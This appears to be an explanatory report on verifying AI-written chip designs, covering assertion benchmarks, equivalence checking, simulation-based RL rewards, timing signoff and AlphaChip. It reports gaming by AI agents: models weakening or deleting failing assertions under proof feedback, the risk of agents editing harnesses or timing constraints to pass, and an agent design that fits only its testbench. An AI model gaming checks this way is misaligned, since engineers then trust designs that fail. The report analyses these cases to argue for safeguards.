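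In 184 of those 211 attempts (87 percent), at least one assertion failed on the faulty design. But in 122 attempts, at least one assertion failed on the correct design, so a failure on the faulty one may have had nothing to do with the bug. The totals imply that between 62 and 89 of the 211 sets, or at most 42 percent, rejected the faulty design and accepted the correct one.

In one of the impressive successes, the model GLM 5.1 caught a real bug in a network component that should pass data from side A to side B and from B to A. The faulty version sent data back out of the side it came from, so any property about one side alone would pass. GLM 5.1 wrote helper logic that counted the items on their way from A to B, and required side B to offer data whenever the count was above zero. All eight of its assertions held on the correct design, and six failed on the faulty one.

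Nie and colleagues also let five models revise their assertions on 40 modules, with up to seven rounds of feedback from VC Formal. On average, the share of assertions that passed rose by 21 percentage points and fault detection by 11, but detection went up and down between rounds because models often weakened or deleted failing assertions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, detection fell from 100 to 61 percent within two rounds. Feedback that rewards passing proofs can therefore make the check worse. A company that uses properties to decide whether to accept AI-written designs should not let the agent that must pass them also edit them. For the same reason, a repair agent should not be allowed to edit the harness in FormalRTL.

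The benchmark also has a selection effect. People first excluded faults that assertions could not meaningfully detect. Nie and colleagues then kept a module only if their own pipeline, which also used language models, had produced assertions for it that all passed, left no statement outside the proof core and detected every remaining fault. So full scores were possible on every module, and the twelve models may do worse on modules where the pipeline failed.

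Shashank found that, on four hardware designs, accepting a requirement whenever the AI's own assertions passed wrongly certified 23 percent of the requirements that the designs violated. Shashank's alternative has two language models each translate every requirement into a property without seeing the design or each other's work. A tool then searches for a behavior that one property accepts and the other rejects, and a person decides from a short waveform which property is right. This approach wrongly certified none of the violated hardware requirements.

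The result comes from one author testing their own method on a few designs. Two independent translations can also still share a mistake. In the same work's software experiments, both translations misread one ambiguous phrase the same way, and the method certified three violations.

### Gaps in human-written properties

Engineers also leave gaps, such as the 18 percent of registers outside every cone. A fair test would compare AI-written properties with those engineers write, not with a perfect set. *AssertGen* adds that assertions usually target selected important properties, so a set can be useful without detecting most inserted faults. Its assertions detected 31 percent of the faults in a controller for I²C, a common serial bus, while those from two earlier AI methods detected less than 2 percent.

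None of these evaluations includes properties that engineers wrote for the same designs. Language models generated the reference assertions in Nie and colleagues' benchmark, and Wu and colleagues compare models only with one another. Zheng and colleagues list FVEval, a benchmark with 79 cases by human experts, but it tests whether a model can translate a given description into one property, not whether it can do the harder job of deciding what to check.

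The closest figures for engineers and models aren't comparable. The cones of Feng and colleagues' property set covered 82 percent of the registers, while the best model in Wu and colleagues' test averaged 66 percent. But the designs differ, and the engineers had worked on their set until they considered it nearly finished, while the models had one attempt. On another unit, which had no simulation tests, engineers raised cone coverage to 100 percent over the project, not counting dead code and logic they had reviewed and waived. A useful comparison would need the same specification and faulty designs for engineers and models, and a record of the hours the engineers needed.

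## Simulation and equivalence checking as judges of AI-written Verilog

Researchers seldom use properties to score language models on writing Verilog. They usually simulate each answer with a testbench or, more recently, check whether it is equivalent to a reference design. The same model can get very different scores from the two methods.

Suppose a one-sentence specification asks for the position of the highest request line that is 1. There are four lines, and two models each write a version.

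| Request lines | Reference | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Version A is wrong because it picks the lowest line. Version B differs from the reference only when no line is 1, a case the sentence doesn't cover. A testbench that raises one line at a time passes both versions, so it misses the error in Version A. An equivalence checker rejects both, with the counterexamples 0110 for A and 0000 for B. Version B is acceptable if the rest of the chip ignores the output when there is no request, but the checker will still reject it unless the reference marks that case as a don't-care.

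### From VerilogEval to CVDP

*VerilogEval*, which Nvidia researchers published in 2023, has 156 problems in the style of the teaching website HDLBits, with reference solutions that average 16 lines. *RTLLM* has 50 designs that average 48 lines. In both, a model receives a description and writes the Verilog, and a testbench checks whether it is correct.

These problems no longer separate strong models well. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports that the best published VerilogEval scores are above 95 percent. Nvidia's newer benchmark, CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), is harder. Its 783 problems also cover changing existing code, fixing bugs and writing testbenches, and 166 of them require an agent that can edit files and run tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reported in March that frontier models still scored relatively low on it.

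| Benchmark | Model | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One | 80.1% |
| VerilogEval | GPT-5.3 | Repeated, with access to the evaluator | 100% |
| RTLLM | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One | 74.0% |
| CVDP, 302 code-writing problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One | 33.6% |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result was the best published on those 302 problems when *ChipCraftBrain* appeared in April. All four models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

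The perfect score comes from *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), in which an agent edits its code, runs the benchmark's evaluator and keeps any version that passes. The paper counts a task as solved once one version passes, so the score measures how well an agent can satisfy the tests with repeated attempts. An agent in a chip company would work similarly, but the result is only as reliable as the tests.

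Test settings can also affect how models rank. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested seven models on 60 new design tasks and at first limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Three models reached the limit and returned no usable code on up to 22 tasks. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model rose from fifth place to first. Bhadra notes that other conditions also changed between the runs, including the program that extracts code from answers, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

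### Answers the models may have seen

Many benchmark problems come from textbooks, teaching sites and public code, which companies also use to train language models. A model may therefore reproduce a solution from memory, a problem known as data contamination.

Ghorab and colleagues, who created the *NotSoTiny* benchmark described earlier, looked for signs of this in 11 models from the second half of 2024. They gave each model a reference solution and measured the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it predicted least well. If even those probabilities were high, the model had probably been trained on the text. RTLLM's solutions were consistently easier to predict than those in *NotSoTiny*. This is consistent with memorization, but conventional code is also easier to predict than the unusual code in hobby projects, and the test can't fully separate the two effects.

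Nvidia withholds CVDP's reference solutions to protect the benchmark, so nobody outside the company can insert faults into them to measure how well the tests catch errors.

### Faults that the testbenches miss

Bhadra used the mutation method from the previous section to check the testbenches in the RTLLM benchmark. Of its 50 designs, 46 were suitable for the audit. For 72 percent of those, the testbench caught fewer than 95 percent of the faults.

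Three testbenches caught none of the faults. Two of them missed a fault that inverted a main output, so a model could return the opposite of the right answer and still pass. One of the four designs that Bhadra left out had a reference solution that failed its own testbench.

The 72 percent figure needs some caution. Some inserted changes don't alter a circuit's behavior, so even a perfect testbench can miss them. Bhadra works alone and had to correct the audit of the 60 new tasks twice, which reduced the number of testbenches that passed from 60 to 46. The inverted outputs are firmer evidence, because Bhadra examined those faults individually.

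### Two judges for the same answers

*NotSoTiny* allows a direct comparison of simulation and equivalence checking. Its designs come from Tiny Tapeout, a program that puts many small circuits by students, hobbyists and engineers on one shared chip. Ghorab and colleagues removed the body of one module from a project and asked a model to restore it using only the rest of the project. The removed modules average 118 lines.

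They collected 1,572 projects, which gave 5,309 such tasks, and 3,062 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The self-check described earlier left 1,114.

Three models took the projects' own tests, and 95 to 97 percent of their syntactically valid answers passed. Equivalence checking gave a very different picture. These are the four best of the 11 models in that experiment:

| Model | Valid Verilog | Proved equivalent | Proved equivalent, as a share of valid answers |
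|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 86.8% | 23.4% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 25% |

The last column is the fairest comparison with the 95 to 97 percent, since both leave out code that doesn't compile.

The tests were weak. The median testbench exercised about 67 percent of its project's code and contained a single assertion. Only about 26 percent of the testbenches had more than one assertion and at least 80 percent coverage. If a test checks one output pin that doesn't depend on the missing module, any module that compiles will pass.

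All 11 models were openly available and from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Ghorab and colleagues refresh the benchmark every six months with new Tiny Tapeout designs, so that models are less likely to have trained on its tasks. The July 2026 release, *NotSoTiny 26 07*, has 1,146 tasks.

### When a different module is not a wrong one

The model never receives a specification, so it has to guess what the original author wanted. Suppose the missing module drives a digit on a display, and the original leaves the display blank for inputs from 10 to 15. The model might write a module that shows the letters A to F instead. If the rest of the project sends only digits from 0 to 9, either module works equally well, but the equivalence checker compares the two modules by themselves and returns 10 as a counterexample.

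An unfinished proof also seems to count as a failure, which is right for deciding whether to accept a design but makes the models look worse than they are. A model could write a correct module that numbers its internal states differently from the original, and the tool could fail to prove the two equivalent within its limits.

Ghorab and colleagues also report a more lenient score. Yosys divides each design into parts, and the four models above matched 58 to 67 percent of these on average, so many of the answers that failed were partly right.

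The share of modules that would work in their projects must lie between the two scores, and the weakness of the tests suggests it is much closer to the lower one. Checking the whole project with the new module in place would narrow the range, because inputs that never reach the module could no longer cause a mismatch. However, the larger proofs would fail to finish more often.

### How strong the proof is

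The *NotSoTiny* flow uses the Yosys command `equiv_simple` for combinational logic and `equiv_induct`, which applies k-induction, for circuits with registers. Ghorab and colleagues describe a full induction, which first shows that the outputs agree from the reset state and then that this agreement carries forward.

YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* describes a weaker result, that `equiv_induct` proves two circuits will not diverge after they have produced equal outputs for a given number of cycles. A comment in a Yosys test file, added in YosysHQ's *Use sat -tempinduct and comments for why equiv_opt not sufficient*, explains that the command does only the induction step, not the base case. The developers switched that test to `sat -tempinduct`, which does both.

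The `equiv_induct` command can prove two circuits "equivalent" even if their outputs never agree. For example, two copies of the clock divider from an earlier section, `half <= ~half`, have opposite outputs on every tick if one starts at 0 and the other at 1. But if their outputs were ever equal, they would stay equal from then on, and that is all `equiv_induct` has to prove.

This gap probably affects few of the scores. The *NotSoTiny* script may check the first cycles separately, as the paper's description implies. If a module has a reset input, the induction step also covers clock cycles when the reset is active, so a wrong reset value normally breaks the proof. The gap matters mainly for modules that take their starting value from an `initial` statement. The July 2026 release contains at least one of these, a circuit that controls pulse width.

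Ghorab and colleagues also warn that bugs may go undetected if they take more than 30 cycles to appear. In the induction step, such a bug would more likely make the proof fail, because the tool would find two states whose outputs agree for 30 cycles and then differ. The model would rightly get a failing mark, but a correct module can get the same mark if the proof fails on states that the circuit never reaches.

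The documentation recommends adding simulation, which can show that the two circuits start in sync. A company that uses this command to decide whether to accept a design needs either that simulation or a command that includes the base case.

### When the model writes its own specification

*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the missing specification by having the model write one. The model describes a design in English, using no more characters than the code has, then writes new RTL from that description alone. Commercial tools from Cadence compare the result with the original. The benchmark has 10,028 designs, and the experiments on this task used a sample of 420.

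In other tasks, the model may describe the design in Python instead, restore a hidden block, or fix a real bug from an issue report. The best results among eight models were:

| Task | Best model | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a design from an English description | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.1% |
| Rebuild a design from a Python version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% |
| Restore a hidden block | Llama 3.3 | 28.2% |
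| Fix a reported bug | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 80.1 percent of VerilogEval's problems in the standard test, but 62.2 percent when it had to describe each design and rebuild it from the description. The extra step therefore accounts for part of the drop to 23.1 percent, and the harder designs account for the rest. A failure can also come from a bad description rather than bad Verilog. GPT-4o wrote that a checksum circuit updates "certain bits" without listing them, and could not rebuild the circuit from that description.

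Some failures are plainly errors. In one task, the hidden line set an overflow flag for a circuit that both adds and subtracts. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the textbook formula for addition, which is wrong for subtraction. A testbench that tested only addition would have missed the error.

The bug-fixing score is harder to interpret, because a fix has to be equivalent to the maintainer's patch. Those patches add 42 lines and remove 29 on average. If a patch also changes something that the issue report doesn't mention, a model that fixes only the reported bug will fail. For one processor bug, Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right place in the code but added a special case, and the result failed the check.

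Contamination is also possible here. About 9,000 of the designs come from four public collections of AI-generated Verilog that researchers built for training models.

### Designs that several models agree on

All these benchmarks have a reference because someone had already written the answer, but a company that asks a model for a new block has none. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement between models can replace a reference.

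Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Coder, which four companies trained separately, each wrote five versions of every design. Cadence's JasperGold then compared the versions in pairs and grouped those it proved equivalent. An inconclusive result never joined two groups. For each specification, the system took the largest group and counted how many of the four models had contributed to it.

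The specifications were CVDP's 78 tasks for writing RTL from a description, 70 of which were usable. A group counted as correct if its designs passed CVDP's official tests.

| Models that must agree | Specifications accepted | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| No requirement | 70 | 44 | 63% |

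Alvanaki and colleagues repeated the grouping using simulation instead of proof, with testbenches written by language models. When all four models agreed, 84 percent of designs were correct with testbenches from Gemini or GPT-OSS, and 43 percent with those from Claude. For one encoder, Claude's tests did not include the input that would have exposed the faults, so simulation grouped four faulty versions with 16 correct ones.

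With 19 accepted designs, the 95 percent figure has a confidence interval from 75 to 99 percent. Proof was clearly better than the worst set of tests, but the experiment is too small to show that it was better than the best set.

Running the language models on all the specifications cost about $15, and the median specification took 16 minutes, most of it spent comparing pairs of designs. The result did not depend on any single model. When Alvanaki and colleagues removed one of the four, 90 to 100 percent of the designs on which the other three agreed were correct.

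Grouping versions by comparing them in pairs is safe only if two versions that match a third must also match each other. If the checker treats X as a don't-care on both sides, a version of the earlier decoder that leaves `write` as X could match two versions that contradict each other, putting all three in one group. Alvanaki and colleagues found that the members of each group behaved identically in CVDP's tests, so this doesn't seem to have happened in their experiment.

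Proving that several designs are equivalent shows only that they behave the same way, so they could all be wrong. The models were trained on much of the same public code and can misinterpret a specification in the same way. In the RTLCoder example from an earlier section, a model interpreted "a multiple of 3" differently from the dataset's code in all five attempts. If four models had interpreted the phrase that way, an equivalence checker would have proved their designs equivalent, but none would have matched the dataset.

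Models also tend to agree on easy problems, and all four agreed on only 27 percent of the specifications. The remaining 51 specifications would still need ordinary verification. Alvanaki and colleagues present the method as a way to decide which designs can skip early checks, not as a replacement for verification. Correctness was judged by CVDP's own tests, which outsiders cannot audit by inserting faults.

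### Equivalence as a training signal

An automatic check can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model this way in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*. One language model described Verilog from GitHub in English, and another wrote new Verilog from the description. They kept a problem for reinforcement learning only if the new code matched the original, and had about 3,100 left after removing the easy ones. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and had the right format, and 0 otherwise.

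The comparison that Zhu and colleagues call equivalence checking tests whether two designs match in simulation. For a combinational circuit, the program feeds 100,000 random inputs to both designs. For a circuit with registers, it runs 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with a normal reset, and usually another 100 with random resets.

Random inputs can miss simple mistakes. For example, a circuit might be required to output 1 when two 32-bit numbers are equal. Two random numbers are equal about once in 4 billion tries, so a circuit that always outputs 0 would almost certainly earn the full reward. A SAT solver would find the difference immediately.

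To measure how often this happens, the team had a language model insert subtle errors into circuits with registers. The random simulation caught 65 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for testbenches that a language model wrote. It also rejected correct code in only 0.3 percent of cases, compared with 7.6 percent for the testbenches. The simulation therefore gave the better training signal, though it still rewarded about a third of the subtle errors.

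Training still raised scores on the second versions of RTLLM, from 57.2 to 68.0 percent, and VerilogEval, from 65.2 to 68.8 percent. Both benchmarks also judge answers by simulation, and Bhadra's audit covered the same version of RTLLM, so some of the improvement could come from wrong answers that pass their testbenches.

Zhu and colleagues don't compare their simulation-based reward with a formal one. Simulation was fast, as 32 parallel processes could score 15 answers a second, while a proof can take far longer or never finish. It seems feasible to use simulation to reject most of the wrong answers and a solver to check the rest. Training would then need a rule for answers whose proofs don't finish. If those answers earn no reward, the model may learn to write circuits that are easy to prove, which a chip company might welcome.

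### When simulation is the better judge

For a new block without a reference, an engineer can still derive tests from the English description without first writing a whole C++ model or a complete set of properties.

Simulation also copes more easily with designs that take a different number of clock cycles than the reference. Suppose a specification requires a divider to raise a `done` signal when its result is ready, but doesn't limit how long that takes. If the reference needs 16 cycles and a model's version needs 8, a check that compares outputs on every cycle rejects the faster design, while a testbench that waits for `done` passes it. According to *SE3*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, most existing equivalence checkers assume designs with the same cycle-by-cycle behavior, although many useful optimizations change it. Their checker drops that assumption, and the transaction checks used with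 C++ models can also allow for different delays, though an engineer using those tools may still have to state which results correspond.

Equivalence checkers also cannot handle some circuits. The *NotSoTiny* self-check removed 1,948 of 3,062 modules before any model had answered, though simulation could have given at least some evidence about them. Simulation can also give evidence about a complete processor running real software, which is usually far too large for an equivalence proof.

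An agent that can run the tests without limit may produce a design that works only on those tests. Bhadra's suite therefore has hidden test inputs as well as public ones, and all the published results used the hidden ones. An equivalence check doesn't need hidden inputs, because an agent that sees the whole reference could at worst copy it, and the copy would be correct wherever the reference is.

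## Layout, timing and power checks before manufacture

RTL simulation and equivalence checking both treat the logic between two registers as if it finished instantly, and neither includes any information about where the cells sit or how the wires run. Even after proving that the netlist of the counter from 0 to 9 matches its RTL, engineers need other checks for faults that would make the chips miscount, such as an adder that is too slow, two wires that touch or a supply voltage that sags.

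### Shapes and connections

Design-rule checking (DRC) compares every shape in the layout with the factory's rule file. If the rules require 140 nanometers between wires and the layout software left 120, the wires may fuse in manufacture, and the tool reports the location.

Layout-versus-schematic checking (LVS) compares the netlist with the circuit that the shapes in the layout form. If a strip of metal joins the wires for `en` and `rst` in the counter, LVS fails because the layout has one wire where the netlist has two. DRC still passes if the strip is wide enough and far enough from everything else. The 120-nanometer gap fails DRC but passes LVS, because the two wires don't touch in the drawing.

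The two checks cover every shape and every connection, but neither can detect an error in the netlist itself, so the mistyped counter that runs to 10 would pass both.

### Arriving before the next tick

A register's input must stay steady for a short time before the clock edge (the setup time) and after it (the hold time). According to *Achieving Timing Closure*, a manual for the open-source layout flow OpenLane, a register whose input changes during either period can become metastable, which leaves its stored value unknown.

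Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path between registers. Take the path in the counter from the lowest bit of `count`, through the adder, to the highest bit, and suppose the clock ticks every 2,000 picoseconds (500 MHz). The first register takes 300 ps to show its new value after the edge, the logic takes 1,400 ps, and the second register has a setup time of 100 ps. The time left over is the setup slack:

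slack = 2,000 − (300 + 1,400 + 100) = +200 ps

The path passes. Now let the chip run hot on a low supply voltage, so that all three delays grow by 15 percent:

slack = 2,000 − (345 + 1,610 + 115) = −70 ps

The highest bit now arrives too late, and the register may store a wrong value. The RTL, the netlist and the equivalence proof have not changed. A slower clock would fix the timing error, since this path has enough time at any period of at least 2,070 ps.

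A slower clock can't repair a hold violation, because hold slack doesn't depend on the clock period. Suppose one register feeds another directly, and its new value appears 250 ps after its clock edge. The second register has a hold time of 50 ps, and its clock edge arrives 150 ps later than the first one's, a difference called skew. The hold slack is 250 − 50 − 150 = +50 ps. If the layout software builds a clock network with 250 ps of skew, the slack is −50 ps, and the second register captures the new value one clock cycle early. Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* makes the same point about chips that have come back from manufacture.

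In *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects*, Jeff (2021) warned designers in a shared manufacturing program that older versions of OpenLane had reported designs as successfully completed despite timing problems, including hold violations that would stop the chips from working. The warning probably applied to digital designs in the first two manufacturing runs whose owners had not checked timing with a separate tool. The organizers delayed the second run.

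### Timing constraints are trusted input

Static timing analysis needs no test inputs. It takes the worst delay along every path that the constraint file leaves in, even if no input ever sends a signal that way, and checks it against the clocks declared in the file. By default, the tool requires every path to finish within one clock cycle, according to AMD's *Specifying Timing Exceptions* (2025). Engineers then write exceptions for multicycle paths, which are designed to take longer, and for false paths, which Microchip's *Timing Exceptions* defines as excluded from timing analysis and optimization.

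The counter's path with −70 ps of slack would disappear from the report if someone added the second line below:

```tcl
create_clock -period 2.0 [get_ports clk]
set_false_path -to [get_pins count_reg*/D]
```

Changing the period in the first line to 2.5 has a similar effect. The tool would report a slack of +430 ps, but the real clock would still tick every 2,000 ps and the chip would still fail.

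According to SemiWiki, leaving out a valid timing exception makes the tools do unnecessary work but doesn't harm the chip, while declaring an invalid one can result in a chip that appears to pass all its checks but doesn't work.

A timing exception can depend on the logic, as in the two-cycle multiplier described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Early Simulation Of Multi-Cycle Paths And False Paths*. Its constraint allows the product two cycles to reach the result register. If that register loads on every cycle, it stores an unfinished product after the first cycle of each multiplication. RTL simulation doesn't expose the error, because a simulated multiplication takes no time. The designer has to add an enable signal that stops the register from loading until the product is ready.

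Whether the enable does its job is a question for a property checker. Let `load` be 1 when new operands enter and `capture` be 1 when the result register loads. The exception is safe if this property holds:

`load |=> !capture`

Vineeth B, Sachan and Jain, of Intel, prefer formal verification of timing constraints to gate-level simulation, which runs the netlist with a testbench and is slow, incomplete and done late in the design process. But they note that it may not be possible to verify every timing exception formally. For example, a path from a configuration register may be false only because software never changes that register while the block is running, and the circuit description doesn't include the software.

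The constraint file therefore needs the same protection as the harness in a C++ comparison. An agent allowed to edit it could reach positive slack by declaring a few false paths. Engineers defined the constraints for the earlier AI design tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

### Signals that cross between clocks

Many chips have several independent clocks. When a register on one clock reads a signal from another, the signal will sometimes change inside the register's setup or hold window, whatever the wire delay. According to AMD's guide, such crossings cannot be safely timed, so engineers must either exclude them from timing analysis or only limit their delay. The normal choice is to exclude them with a false path, so something other than timing analysis has to make the crossing safe.

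Designers usually pass a single bit through two registers in a row on the receiving clock, which gives an undecided value time to settle. Passing several bits is harder because a receiver can sample them in the middle of a change. When a four-bit count goes from 7 to 8, for example, it changes from 0111 to 1000, and the receiver could read any of the 16 values. Designers often hold the data still and send one extra bit, called a qualifier, that signals when the receiver should read the data.

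That scheme depends on the layout too. The qualifier takes about two receiving clock cycles to pass through its two registers, and the data has to arrive in that time. *A New Approach to Easily Resolve the Hidden Timing Dangers* lists three resulting bugs: a data bus that takes more than two cycles, one slow bit in the bus, and a slow qualifier. Because engineers have declared the crossing a false path, the layout software doesn't limit the delay on those wires. RTL simulation and the usual early checks on clock crossings miss all three bugs. A few extra buffers usually fix a bug once engineers find it.

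Clock declarations can also be wrong. In *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification*, a check of the constraints found two independent clocks marked as synchronized and a brief false pulse on a path between clocks.

### Power and voltage drop

A wire uses power mainly when it switches. Its average power is

P = a × C × V² × f

where a is the average number of times per tick that the wire goes from 0 to 1, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The layout determines C, but a depends on what the chip is doing. A tool can add up the power of every wire, but the total is only as good as the workload that somebody chose.

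Supply voltage also drops as current flows through the supply wiring. If a block draws 3 amperes through wiring with a resistance of 0.05 ohms, its voltage falls by 0.15 volts. If this slows the counter's path by 12 percent under otherwise normal conditions, the 1,800 ps delay becomes 2,016 ps and the slack falls from +200 to −16 ps. The counter could then fail only when neighboring blocks are active, which no check of the counter alone would predict.

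| Check | What it covers completely | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Every shape | The factory's rule file |
| Layout versus schematic | Every device and connection | The netlist and the rules for reading shapes |
| Static timing | Every path left in by the constraints | Clocks, exceptions and tables of cell delays |
| Clock crossings | Every crossing between declared clocks | Which clocks are independent, and how data crosses |
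| Power and voltage drop | Every wire, for one pattern of activity | The workload |

### AlphaChip and the quality of a layout

All these checks apply in the same way to layouts made by people and by machine learning. The best-known machine learning system for layout is Google's AlphaChip, which uses reinforcement learning to place a block's macros (large ready-made parts such as memories) one at a time on a grid. Other software then places the small cells, and AlphaChip gets a higher reward when the estimated wire length, density and congestion are lower.

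Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman". Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that one TPU generation used 10 AlphaChip layouts, the next used 15 and the one after that used 25, and that Google's Axion processor used 7. They also write that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they had beaten human experts' layouts on the metrics.

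Other researchers dispute the quality of AlphaChip's layouts. Igor Markov, who Goldie and colleagues say holds a senior job at Synopsys, told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip is "not better than annealing", an old method that makes random changes and keeps fewer and fewer of the bad ones. The group behind the main experimental work published its first comparison in 2023. Goldie and colleagues objected that the group had skipped pre-training (practice on earlier blocks), used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper, which it had published, and kept it with an addendum.

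The group then repeated the experiments. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose text now runs to November 2025, used Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many collecting processes as before, twice the suggested number of training rounds and additional 7-nanometer designs. Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip had less total timing violation in six. For the larger designs, human experts did better in five of six cases. Here are four of the placements for a four-core processor in an open 45-nanometer technology, with a target period of 1,300 ps:

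| Placement by | Wire length, relative to the shortest | Worst setup slack | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.43 | −230 ps | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 1.25 | −230 ps | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's placer | 1.00 | −144 ps | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.12 | −97 ps | Under 12 hours of work |

The evidence from public designs favors AlphaChip's critics, but it doesn't settle how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks, which Google has not released. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two commercial tools by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, not counting ties, in a blind internal study in 2020, but the vendors' licenses forbid publishing the comparison.

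The dispute matters less for gating than it seems, because the objections concern quality, cost and reproducibility. After routing, nearly every layout in the study passed the design rules, however the macros had been placed. The exception was one design in one 7-nanometer technology, where every placement had spacing violations because of the way the macros' pins were drawn. Timing analysis would reject all the placements in the table, including the human one. If nothing else changed, the human layout would need a clock period of about 1,397 ps and AlphaChip's about 1,530 ps. A worse placement that passes signoff makes the chip slower or larger, but the chip still computes the right results.

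This separation will matter more as layouts become more unusual. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which optimizes a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into blocks. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), they recall that AlphaChip once arranged components in a doughnut shape, which surprised engineers but proved better. Engineers can't judge such a layout well by eye, but DRC and timing analysis can check it like any other.

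These later steps give an agent fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Cadence's Rob Knoth told Tom's Hardware that some tools used after RTL take "days to weeks" for a single run, and trade-offs between speed, power and area rarely have one right answer.

### AI-written designs taken through to layout

*CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) took AI-written designs from an English description to a finished layout. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each circuit in a hardware language built inside Lean, a proof assistant. Its compiler rejects mismatched bit widths and incomplete case lists, then translates the design into SystemVerilog. Open-source tools handled the remaining steps to layout, using SkyWater's 130-nanometer technology. In the last three columns below, the shares are of only those designs that passed RTL simulation.

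| Benchmark | Passed RTL simulation | Synthesized | Passed layout, DRC and LVS | Passed simulation of the final netlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, 156 problems | 83.3% | 100% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| RTLLM, 50 problems | 68.0% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| ResBench, 56 problems | 78.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CVDP, 168 problems | 40.5% | 100% | 97.1% | 27.9% |

In the CVDP row, 68 designs passed RTL simulation, 66 of them produced a clean layout, and only 19 passed simulation as a netlist after layout. Only 21 had passed simulation right after synthesis, so nearly all the losses came before layout. SystemVerilog that the same model wrote directly did about as badly, with 30 to 33 percent passing after layout. The failures could come from testbenches that don't work with netlists, registers without a reset, or real differences between RTL and netlist. Checking each netlist for equivalence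 with its RTL would help distinguish these causes.

Wrong circuits with clean layouts were also common. In a separate test on 50 VerilogEval problems, 47 designs passed DRC and LVS but only 35 passed RTL simulation, so at least 12 could be manufactured but did the wrong thing. One design from the main run, a set of eight registers that should have reset without waiting for a clock edge, went through layout without trouble but gave wrong outputs in 44 of 436 samples.

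One design started with a slack of −0.37 nanoseconds under a tight clock. The agent raised it to +0.35 when it was given timing reports, but the slack stayed at −0.37 when the agent was trying only to reduce area.

Lean can also check proofs. The agent proved that its circuit matched a formal specification on 19 of 30 problems when it could see what remained to be proved at each step, and on 16 when it wrote the whole proof at once. These proofs cover only the Lean source, so a bug in the translation to SystemVerilog could still produce a different circuit.

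### A matrix unit that fits its testbench

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, had agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 reduce the energy use of an open matrix multiplication unit, an 8-by-8 array of multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The agents could rewrite the RTL freely but had to keep its inputs, outputs and cycle-by-cycle protocol. A script put each version through synthesis and layout with a clock period of 600 ps, which the agents couldn't change, and applied five tests:

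- The RTL matches a Python model on random and corner-case inputs.
- The netlist after routing matches on the same inputs.
- Setup and hold slack are both at least 0.
- The routing has no design-rule violations.
- The area is at most 1.1 times the original's.

| | Original | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiplication and addition | 578.9 fJ | 128.8 fJ |
| Power | 34.7 mW | 7.7 mW |
| Area | 5,559 μm² | 2,507 μm² |

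Energy per multiplication is the power times the duration of a 456-tick run, divided by the run's 16,384 multiplications. For the original design, 34.7 mW × 456 × 600 ps ÷ 16,384 gives about 579 femtojoules (fJ). On a second set of random inputs that the agents never saw, the best design used 130.1 fJ. Its setup slack was 5.2 ps and its hold slack was 6.3 ps.

Ganesan calls the design "bit-exact" based on a simulation match on the sampled inputs, without an equivalence proof. An agent made the last improvement, which cut the energy from 188.2 to 128.8 fJ, by storing incoming data in a ring buffer. The resulting design works only if each load of weights takes exactly eight cycles. The testbench always loads weights in eight cycles, but Ganesan notes that another host might not. Sequential equivalence checking against the original RTL would probably have found a counterexample with a different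 load length. The engineer could then have added the eight-cycle rule as an assumption, and whoever connects the unit to a chip would have to prove that it holds.

Tools measured the slack, rule violations, area and energy, so an agent's claims could not affect them directly, but the results are still estimates based on a model of the chip. The 7-nanometer technology is a prediction made for research, so no factory can build the design as it stands. The power figure comes from a simulation that ignores gate delays and so misses the extra switching they cause. The five tests do not check voltage drop or whether the layout matches the schematic (LVS).

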